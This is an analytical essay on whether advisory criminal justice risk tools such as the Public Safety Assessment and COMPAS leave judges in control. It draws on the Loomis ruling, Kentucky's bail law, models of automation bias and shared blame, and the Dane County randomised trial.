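# Whether AI that only gives advice leaves humans in control: the evidence from criminal justice risk tools

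## Risk tools in court and the claim that the judge still decides

Criminal justice risk tools are scoring systems that estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or to face a new arrest or conviction. Judges, probation officers and parole boards in the United States consult them, and Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, cites a survey that found at least one in use in every state. In court they are normally advisory-only tools, meaning that they may predict or recommend, but a person must make the decision. Many institutions now use AI systems in serious decisions on the same condition, which is meant to keep the person in control. Criminal courts have an unusually long record of evidence on whether it does.

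### Bail and sentencing

A bail hearing, or first appearance hearing, takes place soon after an arrest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the judge's task as deciding whether to release the arrested person until the case ends and, if so, on what conditions. Because no court has yet found the person guilty, the usual view is that the risks of release must justify jail before trial. The two main risks are that the person will miss a later court date and that police will arrest them for a new crime in the meantime. Together these make up pretrial misconduct. New York's statute directs judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, while Arizona and Iowa have judges consider both risks along with other factors.

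In Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of a randomised trial of one such tool, judges mainly choose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail. The judge works from a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer may add information about the person's job, family and years in the area, and the prosecutor may add information about the arrest or the criminal record. Kentucky's procedure was even more limited in the years Albright studied. A court employee interviewed the arrested person, then telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking and described the case. The judge set bail in a few minutes.

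Sentencing comes after a finding of guilt and has more purposes. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a ruling on risk scores at sentencing, lists deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and the separation of offenders from the public. Someone unlikely to offend again may still deserve years in prison for a serious crime, so a risk score is relevant to only part of the decision.

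### What the Public Safety Assessment gives the judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used American pretrial tool that scores risk from age and criminal history. It does not use race or gender. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which publishes the tool's documentation, lists nine factors: age at arrest, a current violent charge, another pending charge, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, a missed court date in the past two years, a missed court date before that, and an earlier sentence of incarceration. The tool produces three scores, each based on a different selection of these factors.

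| Score | Factors that count towards it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear in court | Pending charge; any earlier conviction; missed court dates, recent and older | 1 to 6 |
| New criminal arrest | Age; pending charge; earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions; recent missed court dates; earlier incarceration | 1 to 6 |
| New violent criminal arrest | Violent current charge, with an addition for people aged 20 or younger; pending charge; any earlier conviction; earlier violent convictions | A flag, present or absent |

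Each factor in the PSA carries a fixed number of points, and a conversion table turns the total into the final score. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand or merging the three scores into one, and requires the report to show the person's result on every factor.

APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* states that the PSA on its own neither directs a judge to release or detain anyone nor recommends conditions. Those recommendations come from a separate decision-making framework, which APPR now calls a Release Conditions Matrix. The local officials who write it usually include judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, and jail and pretrial staff. One table assigns a release level to each combination of the two six-point scores, and a second lists the conditions for each level, from court-date reminders up to regular check-ins. The officials can also write exceptions.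 For example, someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, so many jurisdictions tell judges to consider a stricter level for such charges whatever the score.

APPR prefers to call the grid's output "presumptive" conditions, meaning a starting point for the judge, rather than "recommendations". It also leaves detention out of the grid because it treats detention as a legal matter for a separate hearing. In Dane County, however, the framework produced a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond, which the judge received on a printout with the scores and the criminal history behind them. Whether the output is called a presumption or a recommendation, a committee has chosen in advance what should normally happen to people with a given score.

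### Prediction and recommendation

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, builds her study on the distinction between a tool's predictions and its recommendations. A prediction is the tool's estimate of how likely an event is. A recommendation is the action the tool suggests after a policy choice, usually a cut-off, is applied to the prediction. The same predictions can therefore lead to very different recommendations.

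Albright's example is the tool Kentucky used between 2011 and 2013, a checklist that gave each person between 0 and 24 points. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. In June 2011 a new state law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone below 14. About 90% of cases fell below that line, but judges had been granting such release in only 32% of cases. Albright estimates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, and that a cut-off of 2 would have pushed them towards more money bail. The scores and their accuracy are the same under all three cut-offs. The choice of cut-off depends on how many people the state wants to release, and data on misconduct can't settle that.

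She arranges the possible uses of an algorithm along a line with four settings:

1. The judge decides with no information from an algorithm.
2. The judge decides with a prediction.
3. The judge decides with a prediction and a recommendation.
4. A rule built on the algorithm decides.

Advisory-only tools fall between a judge deciding alone and an algorithm deciding alone, and they give the judge either a prediction or a recommendation. Much of the best-known research compares the two extremes to test whether an algorithm could outperform judges, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge receives the advice and may ignore it. Even studies of advice often treat predictions and recommendations together as "the algorithm", which makes it hard to tell which of them influenced the judge.

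### How accurate the tools are

In a review of the field in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most risk tools in use are simple scoring formulas in an older statistical tradition. The PSA's weights appear to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers. COMPAS is a commercial tool whose maker keeps its workings secret, but outside reconstructions suggest that it behaves much like a weighted sum. The reviewers found only one real deployment of more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

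Researchers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released person who went on to commit misconduct than to a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. In *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) examined 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. They reported AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 and called the results "good to excellent". At those values, the tools ranked the wrong person higher in roughly three out of ten such pairs. For sentencing tools, AUCs range from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people, and vary more widely in small studies.

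So the scores are informative but leave a great deal unexplained. A judge could improve on them by using relevant facts that the formula omits, but could easily do worse by reacting to irrelevant ones. The AUC also does not reflect where officials set the cut-off, or show whether about one in ten people with a stated risk of 10% actually commits misconduct. Both matter for advice, but few validation studies check the second.

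### The claim, and its legal form in Loomis

The Arnold Foundation's public leaflet *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* states the position that defenders of such tools take, that "the final decision will always be made by a judge". APPR likewise says the PSA does not replace judicial discretion. This is correct about legal authority, since a PSA score cannot hold anyone in jail. Taken as a claim about control, it also implies that the outcome still depends on the judge's own judgment. In 2016 the Wisconsin court had to decide how much legal weight to give the claim that the judge still decides.

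Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that such scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not challenge a secret formula and that a score derived from group data denied him an individual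 sentence.

He lost. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, within limits. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. And any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must carry a written warning that lists these limits and tells the judge that:

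- the maker has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and determines scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
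- its makers developed it for corrections staff, to guide treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The higher court had weak evidence that the score had not decided this case. It accepted the trial judge's statement, made at a later hearing, that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same". That may well have been true; Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence had it contained no reference to the score. But the judge was describing a hypothetical hearing, and people cannot reliably tell what would have changed their minds. Chief Justice Roggensack, concurring, tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. That distinction depends on how the judge reasoned, and an appeal court can check this only by reading the reasons the judge chose to give. Justice Abrahamson, also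 concurring, complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers.

Some AI researchers put similar weight on the difference between advising and acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, as a safer design than autonomous agents. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system with no means of acting "cannot affect the world", but grants that a forecast can change the events it predicts once someone uses it.

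### Four questions about control

"Control" is too loose a word to measure. It breaks up into four questions that evidence can answer.

1. Does the advice change decisions? The effect of the advice is the difference between what people decide with it and what they would have decided without it. The trial judge in Loomis was asserting that this difference was zero.
2. Are overrides based on relevant information? An override is a human decision that differs from the tool's recommendation, in either direction. A judge who departs from the advice because of a credible threat to a witness is using the authority as intended. One who departs because of a defendant's manner may simply be adding error.
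3. Do outcomes change? Decisions can shift without much following from them. A judge may set cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond, and the person may pay it and go home the same day.
4. Who can change outcomes by changing the advice? If a legislature moves a cut-off and thousands of bail decisions move with it, the legislature holds a share of the control, even though a judge made every one of those decisions.

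Courts and vendors often offer a simpler number, the agreement rate, which is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, whether or not the recommendation caused them. Alone, it is not enough to answer any of the four questions. Judges and tools use much of the same criminal history, so they will often agree even when the tool has no influence. In the Dane County trial, the judge matched the recommendation in about 70% of the cases where the judge had not seen it, according to figures in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The rate also doesn't show whether the decisions that departed from the recommendation were wise or random, or what happened to the people concerned.

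The agreement rate can also stay the same while the number of people released changes. In 100 cases, for example, the tool might recommend release for 50 people and detention for 50, and the judge might override ten recommendations of each kind. Agreement is then 80%, and 50 people go free. If officials loosen the cut-off so that the tool recommends release for 80, and the judge again overrides ten of each kind, agreement is still 80% but 80 people go free, a change that an auditor tracking only the agreement rate would miss.

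### Why the answers are hard to get

The largest obstacle is the selective labels problem, which is that misconduct can be observed only among people who were free to commit it. When a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court, so the records show mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions. The same gap affects the tools. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that earlier bail decisions censor the outcomes the tools are meant to predict.

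Researchers cannot safely assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because judges may have detained them for reasons missing from the data, such as something in the police account. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) concludes that every method of estimating how detained people would have behaved depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, some studies partly avoid this problem by using the behaviour of people whom a lenient judge released to estimate how a strict judge's detainees would have behaved. At sentencing, a judge may also imprison a low-risk person as retribution, so a decision that conflicts with the score need not be a bad prediction.

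The effect of the advice is easier to isolate if cases with it can be fairly compared with cases without it. Randomly assigning cases to the two groups allows this. Where nobody has run a randomized trial, researchers look for a policy that happened to divide cases in a similar way.

Difference-in-differences compares two groups before and after a change that affected only one of them. Kentucky's 2011 law introduced a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk cases but not for high-risk cases. If release without money bail then rose more in the first group than in the second, the extra rise is the estimated effect. This inference holds only if release rates in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, and if nothing else affected just one group at the same time. The second condition may not hold here, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had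 previously been optional. Albright had to separate the effect of that requirement from that of the recommendation.

A regression discontinuity compares people just on either side of a cut-off. People with 13 points and people with 14 are nearly alike, but after June 2011 only those with 13 received the lenient recommendation, so a sudden jump in bail decisions between them probably comes from crossing the cut-off. The method is much less informative about people far from the cut-off. It also misleads if something else changes at the same point. In Kentucky, the label that the judge heard also switched from "moderate" to "high" at 14, and had done so before the law. Albright therefore measured how much the jump grew once the recommendation was introduced.

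## Why advice might take over a decision, and why it might not

Comparing cases with and without advice can show that judges decided differently, but not why. The reason matters because some influence is harmless. A judge who learns from a printout that a defendant has missed several court dates, and therefore sets stricter conditions, has used the tool as intended. Judges start to lose control when they follow a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with the information it gives about the defendant. They may not check it, their own estimate may shift towards the tool's number, overriding it may take effort to justify, or following it may give them someone else to blame.

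### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. It leads people to overlook problems the machine fails to flag (errors of omission) and to act on its wrong advice (errors of commission). A research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), traces the bias largely to attention. It found the bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They may still reduce it. In a flight simulation described in *Check the box!*, a study of hiring decisions, participants who were warned about the bias and urged to verify the system did better than the rest.

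Wrong advice can make even experienced people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

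Bail judges also work quickly and see many similar cases, so the same thing could happen to them, though haste alone doesn't show that it does. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that time pressure increased dependence on automation in some experiments and reduced it in others. It also describes a clean way to measure the bias, by counting the cases where someone reaches the right answer alone and then gives it up for wrong advice. Court records rarely allow this, because they contain only the judge's final decision and nobody learns what the right decision was for people who were jailed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the court studies so far do not suggest over-reliance.

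### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring is the tendency to settle near a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) reports experiments in which experienced legal professionals gave sentences closer to a suggested one, even when they had rolled the dice that determined it. Experience did not reduce the effect. A high number seems to have made incriminating arguments easier to think of, which led to longer sentences.

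*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies of legal decisions. In those with a control group, anchors moved the average answer by a little over half a standard deviation, though there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis across many fields, also found a large effect overall. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or measured something different from the answer, so the dice result may be unusual.

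The second exception matters more for risk tools. A PSA score of 5 out of 6 is not in dollars or months, so it should be a weak anchor for a bail amount or a prison term. A tool that proposed a specific amount or term would probably be a stronger anchor.

### The effort of an override

Following a recommendation is often less work than rejecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A court that requires written reasons for every override also makes rejecting a recommendation more work, even if the requirement is meant to make judges think.

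Overriding a recommendation can take very little effort. In Kentucky, Albright notes, a judge could do it by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the court employee on the phone. If judges agree with recommendations to avoid the effort of overriding them, this should have had little effect in Kentucky, and judges elsewhere should override less often as the paperwork grows.

### Shared blame

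Because of the selective labels problem, the public can see a mistaken release but not a mistaken detention. McKay points out in *Who decides?* (2025) that this may push judges to be harsher, and that loan officers are in a similar position because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay.

Albright builds this asymmetry into a model of a judge who cares about reputation. The judge chooses between lenient bail, which requires no money, and harsh bail, which may lead to detention. Lenient bail is costly to the judge only if the person goes on to commit misconduct. Harsh bail is costly only if the person stays in jail. If someone pays harsh bail and then commits misconduct, the public concludes that the judge was right to be strict. The judge therefore sets harsh bail when

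*chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake > chance of detention × cost of detaining*

In this model, a recommendation for lenient bail could inform the judge about risk, or it could make a visible mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the legislature that wrote the recommendation. If it only informed judges, Kentucky's 2011 law should have changed nothing, because judges already had access to the risk level and the recommendation followed mechanically from it. If it made mistakes less damaging, lenient bail should have become more common for the low- and moderate-risk defendants it covered and stayed the same for high-risk ones. Albright's results fit the second explanation.

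A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Assume that harsh bail always means detention. Let *p* be the risk of misconduct, *C* the harm to the judge from a visible mistake, and *K* the harm from detaining someone. The judge detains when *p* × *C* is greater than *K*, which means *p* is greater than *K*/*C*. With *K* = 20 and *C* = 100, the cut-off is 0.20. Suppose a release recommendation removes some of the blame and lowers *C* by 30, to 70. The cut-off then rises to 20/70, or about 0.29.

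| Risk of misconduct | Expected cost of release, no recommendation | Expected cost of release, with recommendation | Decision (detaining costs 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 7 | Release either way |
| 0.25 | 25 | 17.5 | Detain without it, release with it |
| 0.35 | 35 | 24.5 | Detain either way |

Defendants with a predicted risk between 0.20 and 0.29 now all go free, although their predictions haven't changed. The effect on a real jail would depend on how many defendants fall in that range.

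Blame can also have the opposite effect and lead the judge to detain more people. If releasing someone against a recommendation to detain added 30 to the loss from a mistake, the cut-off would drop to 20/130, or about 0.15. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this kind of penalty in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their judge loses *a* by jailing someone who would have behaved and *b* by releasing someone who commits misconduct. Without advice, the best cut-off is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A recommendation to detain adds a penalty *d* if the judge releases the person anyway and the person commits misconduct, which lowers the cut-off to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *d*). If *a* is 20 and *b* is 80, the cut-off starts at 0.20, and a penalty of 100 halves it.

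McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties never reduce agreement with the recommendation and never improve the decisions, judged by the original costs *a* and *b*. As the penalties grow, the judge makes less use of their own knowledge of the case, and when the penalties are very large, the judge departs from the advice only when practically certain of being right. If the penalties are that large and the judge knows much more than the tool, giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none.

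They suggest two sources for the penalty. One is institutional. Reviewers who know that a case ended badly may be harder on a judge who departed from the recommended practice. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If the recommended action becomes the judge's reference point, a mistake made against it feels worse than the same mistake made with it. This could happen even if nobody else saw the recommendation, whereas blame can be shared only if others know about it.

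The direct evidence that judges think about blame in this way is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites a report that New York City judges routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, though a binding law is a better excuse than an advisory score. She also cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a person given low bail committed a lethal crime. Those calls came partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

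Shared blame does not necessarily make decisions worse. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge and the tool's designer agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. They acknowledge that where the two disagree, a judge who follows the recommendations more often could make better decisions by the designer's standards. A judge who detains too many people out of fear of headlines might decide better with some political cover. But the officials who wrote the recommendation would then have a real share of the control.

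### What keeps the decision with the judge

Judges often have information that the tool lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what can shape a judge's prediction into recorded facts that the tool also uses, relevant facts that only the judge sees, and noise. Remorse or a gang tattoo might be relevant but missing from the data. Fatigue and a defendant's demeanour are mostly noise. A judge can override the tool because of relevant facts or because of noise, and later evidence bears on which is more common.

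Judges also have aims other than preventing misconduct, so they can fully accept a prediction and still reject the recommendation. Age is the clearest example, because young people often receive high risk scores but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a finding by Stevenson and Doleac that judges resisted harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to the tradition of leniency toward the young.

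Finally, judges may distrust the tool, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people tend to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when they would do better to use them. Other researchers have found the opposite, a preference for algorithmic over human judgment. In bail courts, distrust might build up mainly against advice to release people, because judges who follow that advice will sometimes see it fail, but they will almost never see advice to detain people fail.

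### Learning from advice and deferring to it

Suppose the judge in the example, whose cut-off is 0.20, thinks a defendant's risk is 0.25 and plans to detain him. The tool estimates 0.12. She knows it has a good record with similar defendants, so she revises her estimate to 0.18 and releases him. The advice changes the outcome, but she is still in control because she applies her own standard to better information. A judge who never changed her mind in such cases would be ignoring evidence.

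A second judge releases the same man while still believing that his risk is 0.25, because the recommendation has raised her cut-off for release to 0.29. A third releases him by following the printed recommendation, without estimating his risk. These two judges have deferred to the recommendation, but the court record would look the same for all three.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) compares each decision with the "active decision", the one the person would make if the tool gave no recommendation. The record does not include this active decision. Someone who complies follows the recommendation whichever way it goes, while someone who ignores it makes the active decision regardless. When the recommendation matches the active decision, both make the same choice, which is another reason a high agreement rate is weak evidence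 that people follow the tool. Those who do comply could be learning from the recommendation or deferring to it.

One way to separate these explanations is to ask the judge for a risk estimate as well as a decision. If only the decision changes, the judge has not learned anything about risk. If the estimate changes too, researchers need to check whether it changed by a reasonable amount, since a judge with automation bias may copy the tool's figure. Researchers can also vary how informative the advice is. If a tool recommends release for nearly everyone, its recommendation gives little information about any one defendant, so a judge who is learning from the advice should give it little weight. A judge who wants protection from blame can use it just as well as more informative advice.

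### What each account predicts

Several of these mechanisms may operate at once, but they lead to different expectations.

| Account | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Learning | Judges respond more to accurate and informative advice, and hardly at all to a recommendation that repeats what they already know |
| Automation bias | Judges accept wrong advice even when the file plainly contradicts it, whether the advice is harsh or lenient |
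| Anchoring | Bail amounts and sentences move towards a suggested figure, and move less if judges first commit to their own |
| Effort | Overrides become rarer when they require more work, mainly in cases where the judge has no strong view |
| Shared blame | Decisions move even when estimates of risk do not, and move more when the public can see the recommendation |
| Private information | Overrides cluster in cases with relevant facts that the tool lacks, and improve predictions |
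| Other aims | Overrides follow features such as youth or the seriousness of the crime, even where the judge accepts the prediction |
| Distrust | Judges discount the advice generally, and more so after a visible failure |

*Check the box!* cites flight simulations in which making people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. But accountability could increase that bias in judges if they can share blame with the tool, because a judge who expects to answer for a bad outcome has more use for an excuse.

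Effort and blame are the hardest explanations to tell apart. In the worked example, an override that took the judge 9 units of effort would raise the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.29, just as the reduction in blame did. So if a new recommendation changes decisions when the predictions have stayed the same, learning is an unlikely explanation, but either effort or blame could be the reason. To find out which, researchers would need to vary the paperwork and the publicity separately. They could also study cases where the judge is certain that the advice is wrong. Enough effort could make her follow it anyway, because every override requires that effort, but blame that applies only to mistakes could not.

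## The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

Most studies of places that adopted the PSA could not isolate its effect, as APPR's *PSA Research* acknowledges, because those places changed other parts of their bail systems at the same time. The Dane County trial could isolate the effect because it provided the PSA's advice only in randomly chosen cases.

### How the trial worked

The Access to Justice Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, ran the trial with the county from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff supplied the PSA printout for even-numbered cases and withheld it for odd-numbered ones. Imai and colleagues point out that only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. The lab then followed each case for two years. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid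 for the PSA's development, also paid for part of the research.

Court commissioners, whom most of the papers call judges, hold these first hearings in Dane County. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, report that a hearing typically took three to seven minutes and that a commissioner handled 20 to 40 in an afternoon. If the prosecutor agreed that a signature bond was appropriate, the commissioner usually ordered one.

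Commissioners without the printout still had the police account and the lawyers' statements, and they could look up state court records on a computer in the courtroom. The printout added the scores, the recommendation and a criminal history that was sometimes fuller than the prosecutor's. The lawyers on both sides also received the printout. The trial therefore measured the effect of providing the whole printout, and it cannot show whether commissioners were responding to the scores, the recommendation or the underlying facts.

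### Signature bonds and cash bail

A signature bond, the signed promise to return to court, names a sum of money that the county may claim if the person misses court or breaks a condition. The county rarely tries to collect it. People given cash bail must deposit the full amount to be released, because Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen who put up the money for a fee.

State law allows detention without bail, but Greiner and colleagues describe the procedure as so burdensome that officials considered it unusable. A commissioner who wanted to keep someone in jail would instead set a high cash bail, knowing that the person might not be able to pay. Even a signature bond does not guarantee release, because immigration authorities or a probation violation may keep the person in jail.

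### Separating agreement from effect

The most detailed published counts cover 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial, one for each person arrested. They leave out later arrests because the first bail decision may affect whether police arrest the person again. Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility*, have since developed a method that handles repeat arrests and applied it to the Dane data. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts for first arrests:

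| Tool's recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| All cases | | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions matching the recommendation | | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

Staff calculated a recommendation in every case, whether or not the commissioner saw it. The commissioner's decisions agreed with it in 75.5% of the cases where it was shown and 69.9% of those where it wasn't. The advice therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between about 2 and 10 points.

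Commissioners' decisions matched the tool's recommendations about 70% of the time when they saw the advice, and at roughly the same rate when they didn't. Accounts of the trial often cite the 70% figure as the rate at which judges agreed with the tool. A commissioner could have come close to it without reading anything. In the cases decided without the advice, the tool would have recommended a signature bond 64% of the time, so giving everyone a signature bond would have matched its recommendation in 64% of those cases.

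Commissioners followed the tool's recommendation more often when they were given it, whether it was for cash bail or a signature bond. When the tool recommended cash bail, they set it in 149 of 344 cases (43%) without the advice and in 173 of 335 (52%) with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, they gave one in 510 of 599 cases (85%) without the advice and in 543 of 613 (89%) with it. The increase for cash bail is larger than chance would normally produce, but the increase for signature bonds is less certain, at 3.4 points with a standard error of about 1.9.

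These shifts cancelled out in the totals. Commissioners gave 705 signature bonds in each group, or about three-quarters of cases, so the advice changed who received them but not the number given. Someone who looked only at the overall release rate would have missed this effect.

Commissioners also kept overriding the tool, mostly with more lenient decisions. When it recommended cash bail, they still gave a signature bond in 48% of cases. Automation bias in every case would not produce this pattern, though it could still explain some of the decisions that did change.

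### Why 5.6 points is a minimum

The 5.6 points are a net figure. Suppose that in 100 cases the advice moves the commissioner's decision towards the recommendation in eight and away from it in two, perhaps because a low score seemed implausible given the police account. Agreement rises by six points, but the advice has changed ten decisions. The trial cannot distinguish this from six decisions moving towards the recommendation and none away, because no case appears in both groups. The share of decisions changed is therefore at least 5.6%, and it equals 5.6% only if the advice never moved a decision away from the recommendation. The counts alone would allow a share of about half, but only if the advice moved a great many decisions away from the recommendation.

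The table also records only the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. If a low score led a commissioner to set bail at $300 instead of $2,000, the table would not show the change. In the first year's data, Greiner and colleagues found that bail types and amounts varied less among cases with the printout. They call this difference strong and the shift towards the recommendations mild. Commissioners may have used the printout as a common reference point even when it did not change the type of bond.

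The framework also recommended how closely staff should supervise a person after release, and commissioners rarely if ever specified the level themselves. When they referred someone to the county's pretrial services office without naming a level, staff automatically applied the one on the printout, or used their own judgment if there was no printout. In cases with a printout, the officials who wrote the framework had therefore effectively chosen the level of supervision in advance.

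### The final results

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report on the full trial. They again found modest shifts towards the recommendations, and give the example of people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime:

| Decision at a new-crime score of 5 | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
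| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

The advice clearly made decisions harsher for this group, but most of the change was to the lower band of cash bail, which more people can pay.

The changed decisions had no detectable effect on what happened afterwards. Before their cases ended, 28% of people in the group with the advice had a new arrest or citation, against 27% in the group without it. The researchers also found no significant difference in new violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness. They conclude in their summary that the tool "simply had no effect" on outcomes. That is a little stronger than the data support, because a trial can miss a small effect.

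The researchers offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score meant to predict it. This may be a local problem, because the same lab's studies elsewhere, summarised by APPR, found better results. In Harris County, Texas, for example, the scores separated higher-risk from lower-risk people much more clearly. The court's use of the scores could also partly explain the weak result in Dane County. If high-scoring people received closer supervision, or if the riskiest of them stayed in jail, the differences in risk would look smaller than they were.

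The other explanation is that the bail decision made little difference to behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would commit misconduct on a signature bond but not on, for example, low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either. No one can observe the same person under both decisions, so this estimate depends on stronger assumptions than the randomised comparisons do. If it is roughly right, even perfect predictions could not have helped much, because the bail decision rarely changed whether someone committed misconduct.

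The advice altered few decisions, which also limits how much it could have affected new crime. If it altered 6% of decisions and 5% of the people affected responded to bail, it changed the behaviour of about three people in every 1,000. Some of those changes would have been for the worse, because the advice made some decisions more lenient and others harsher. Even if every altered decision had shifted the chance of a new arrest by 20 percentage points in the same direction, the overall rate would have moved by only about one point, which a trial of this size could easily miss. The result on new crime is therefore weak evidence about how much the advice influenced commissioners, but good evidence that this amount of influence did not change crime rates much.

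### Judge, tool and language model compared

Outcomes may stay the same overall while individual decisions get better or worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues try to measure the quality of the decisions directly in the version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They use the 1,891 first-year cases to compare commissioners alone, commissioners with the PSA, the PSA's recommendation alone, and a language model alone.

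The measure counts two kinds of error. A commissioner may set cash bail unnecessarily, for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, or give a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again. Because of the selective labels problem, only the second error is visible in the records.

Randomisation avoids this problem in comparisons between commissioners with and without the advice. Because the trial assigned cases at random, about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If commissioners with the advice gave signature bonds to more of these people, they must have set unnecessary cash bail for fewer of them. Researchers can therefore calculate the change in unnecessary bail without knowing its level in either group.

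In the earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and had no new arrest when the judge did not have the advice. With the advice, the figure was 503 of 948 (53.1%), so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The two kinds of error together fell by 1.7 points, but a simple calculation gives a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the change could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases. They also found no significant improvement, though a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

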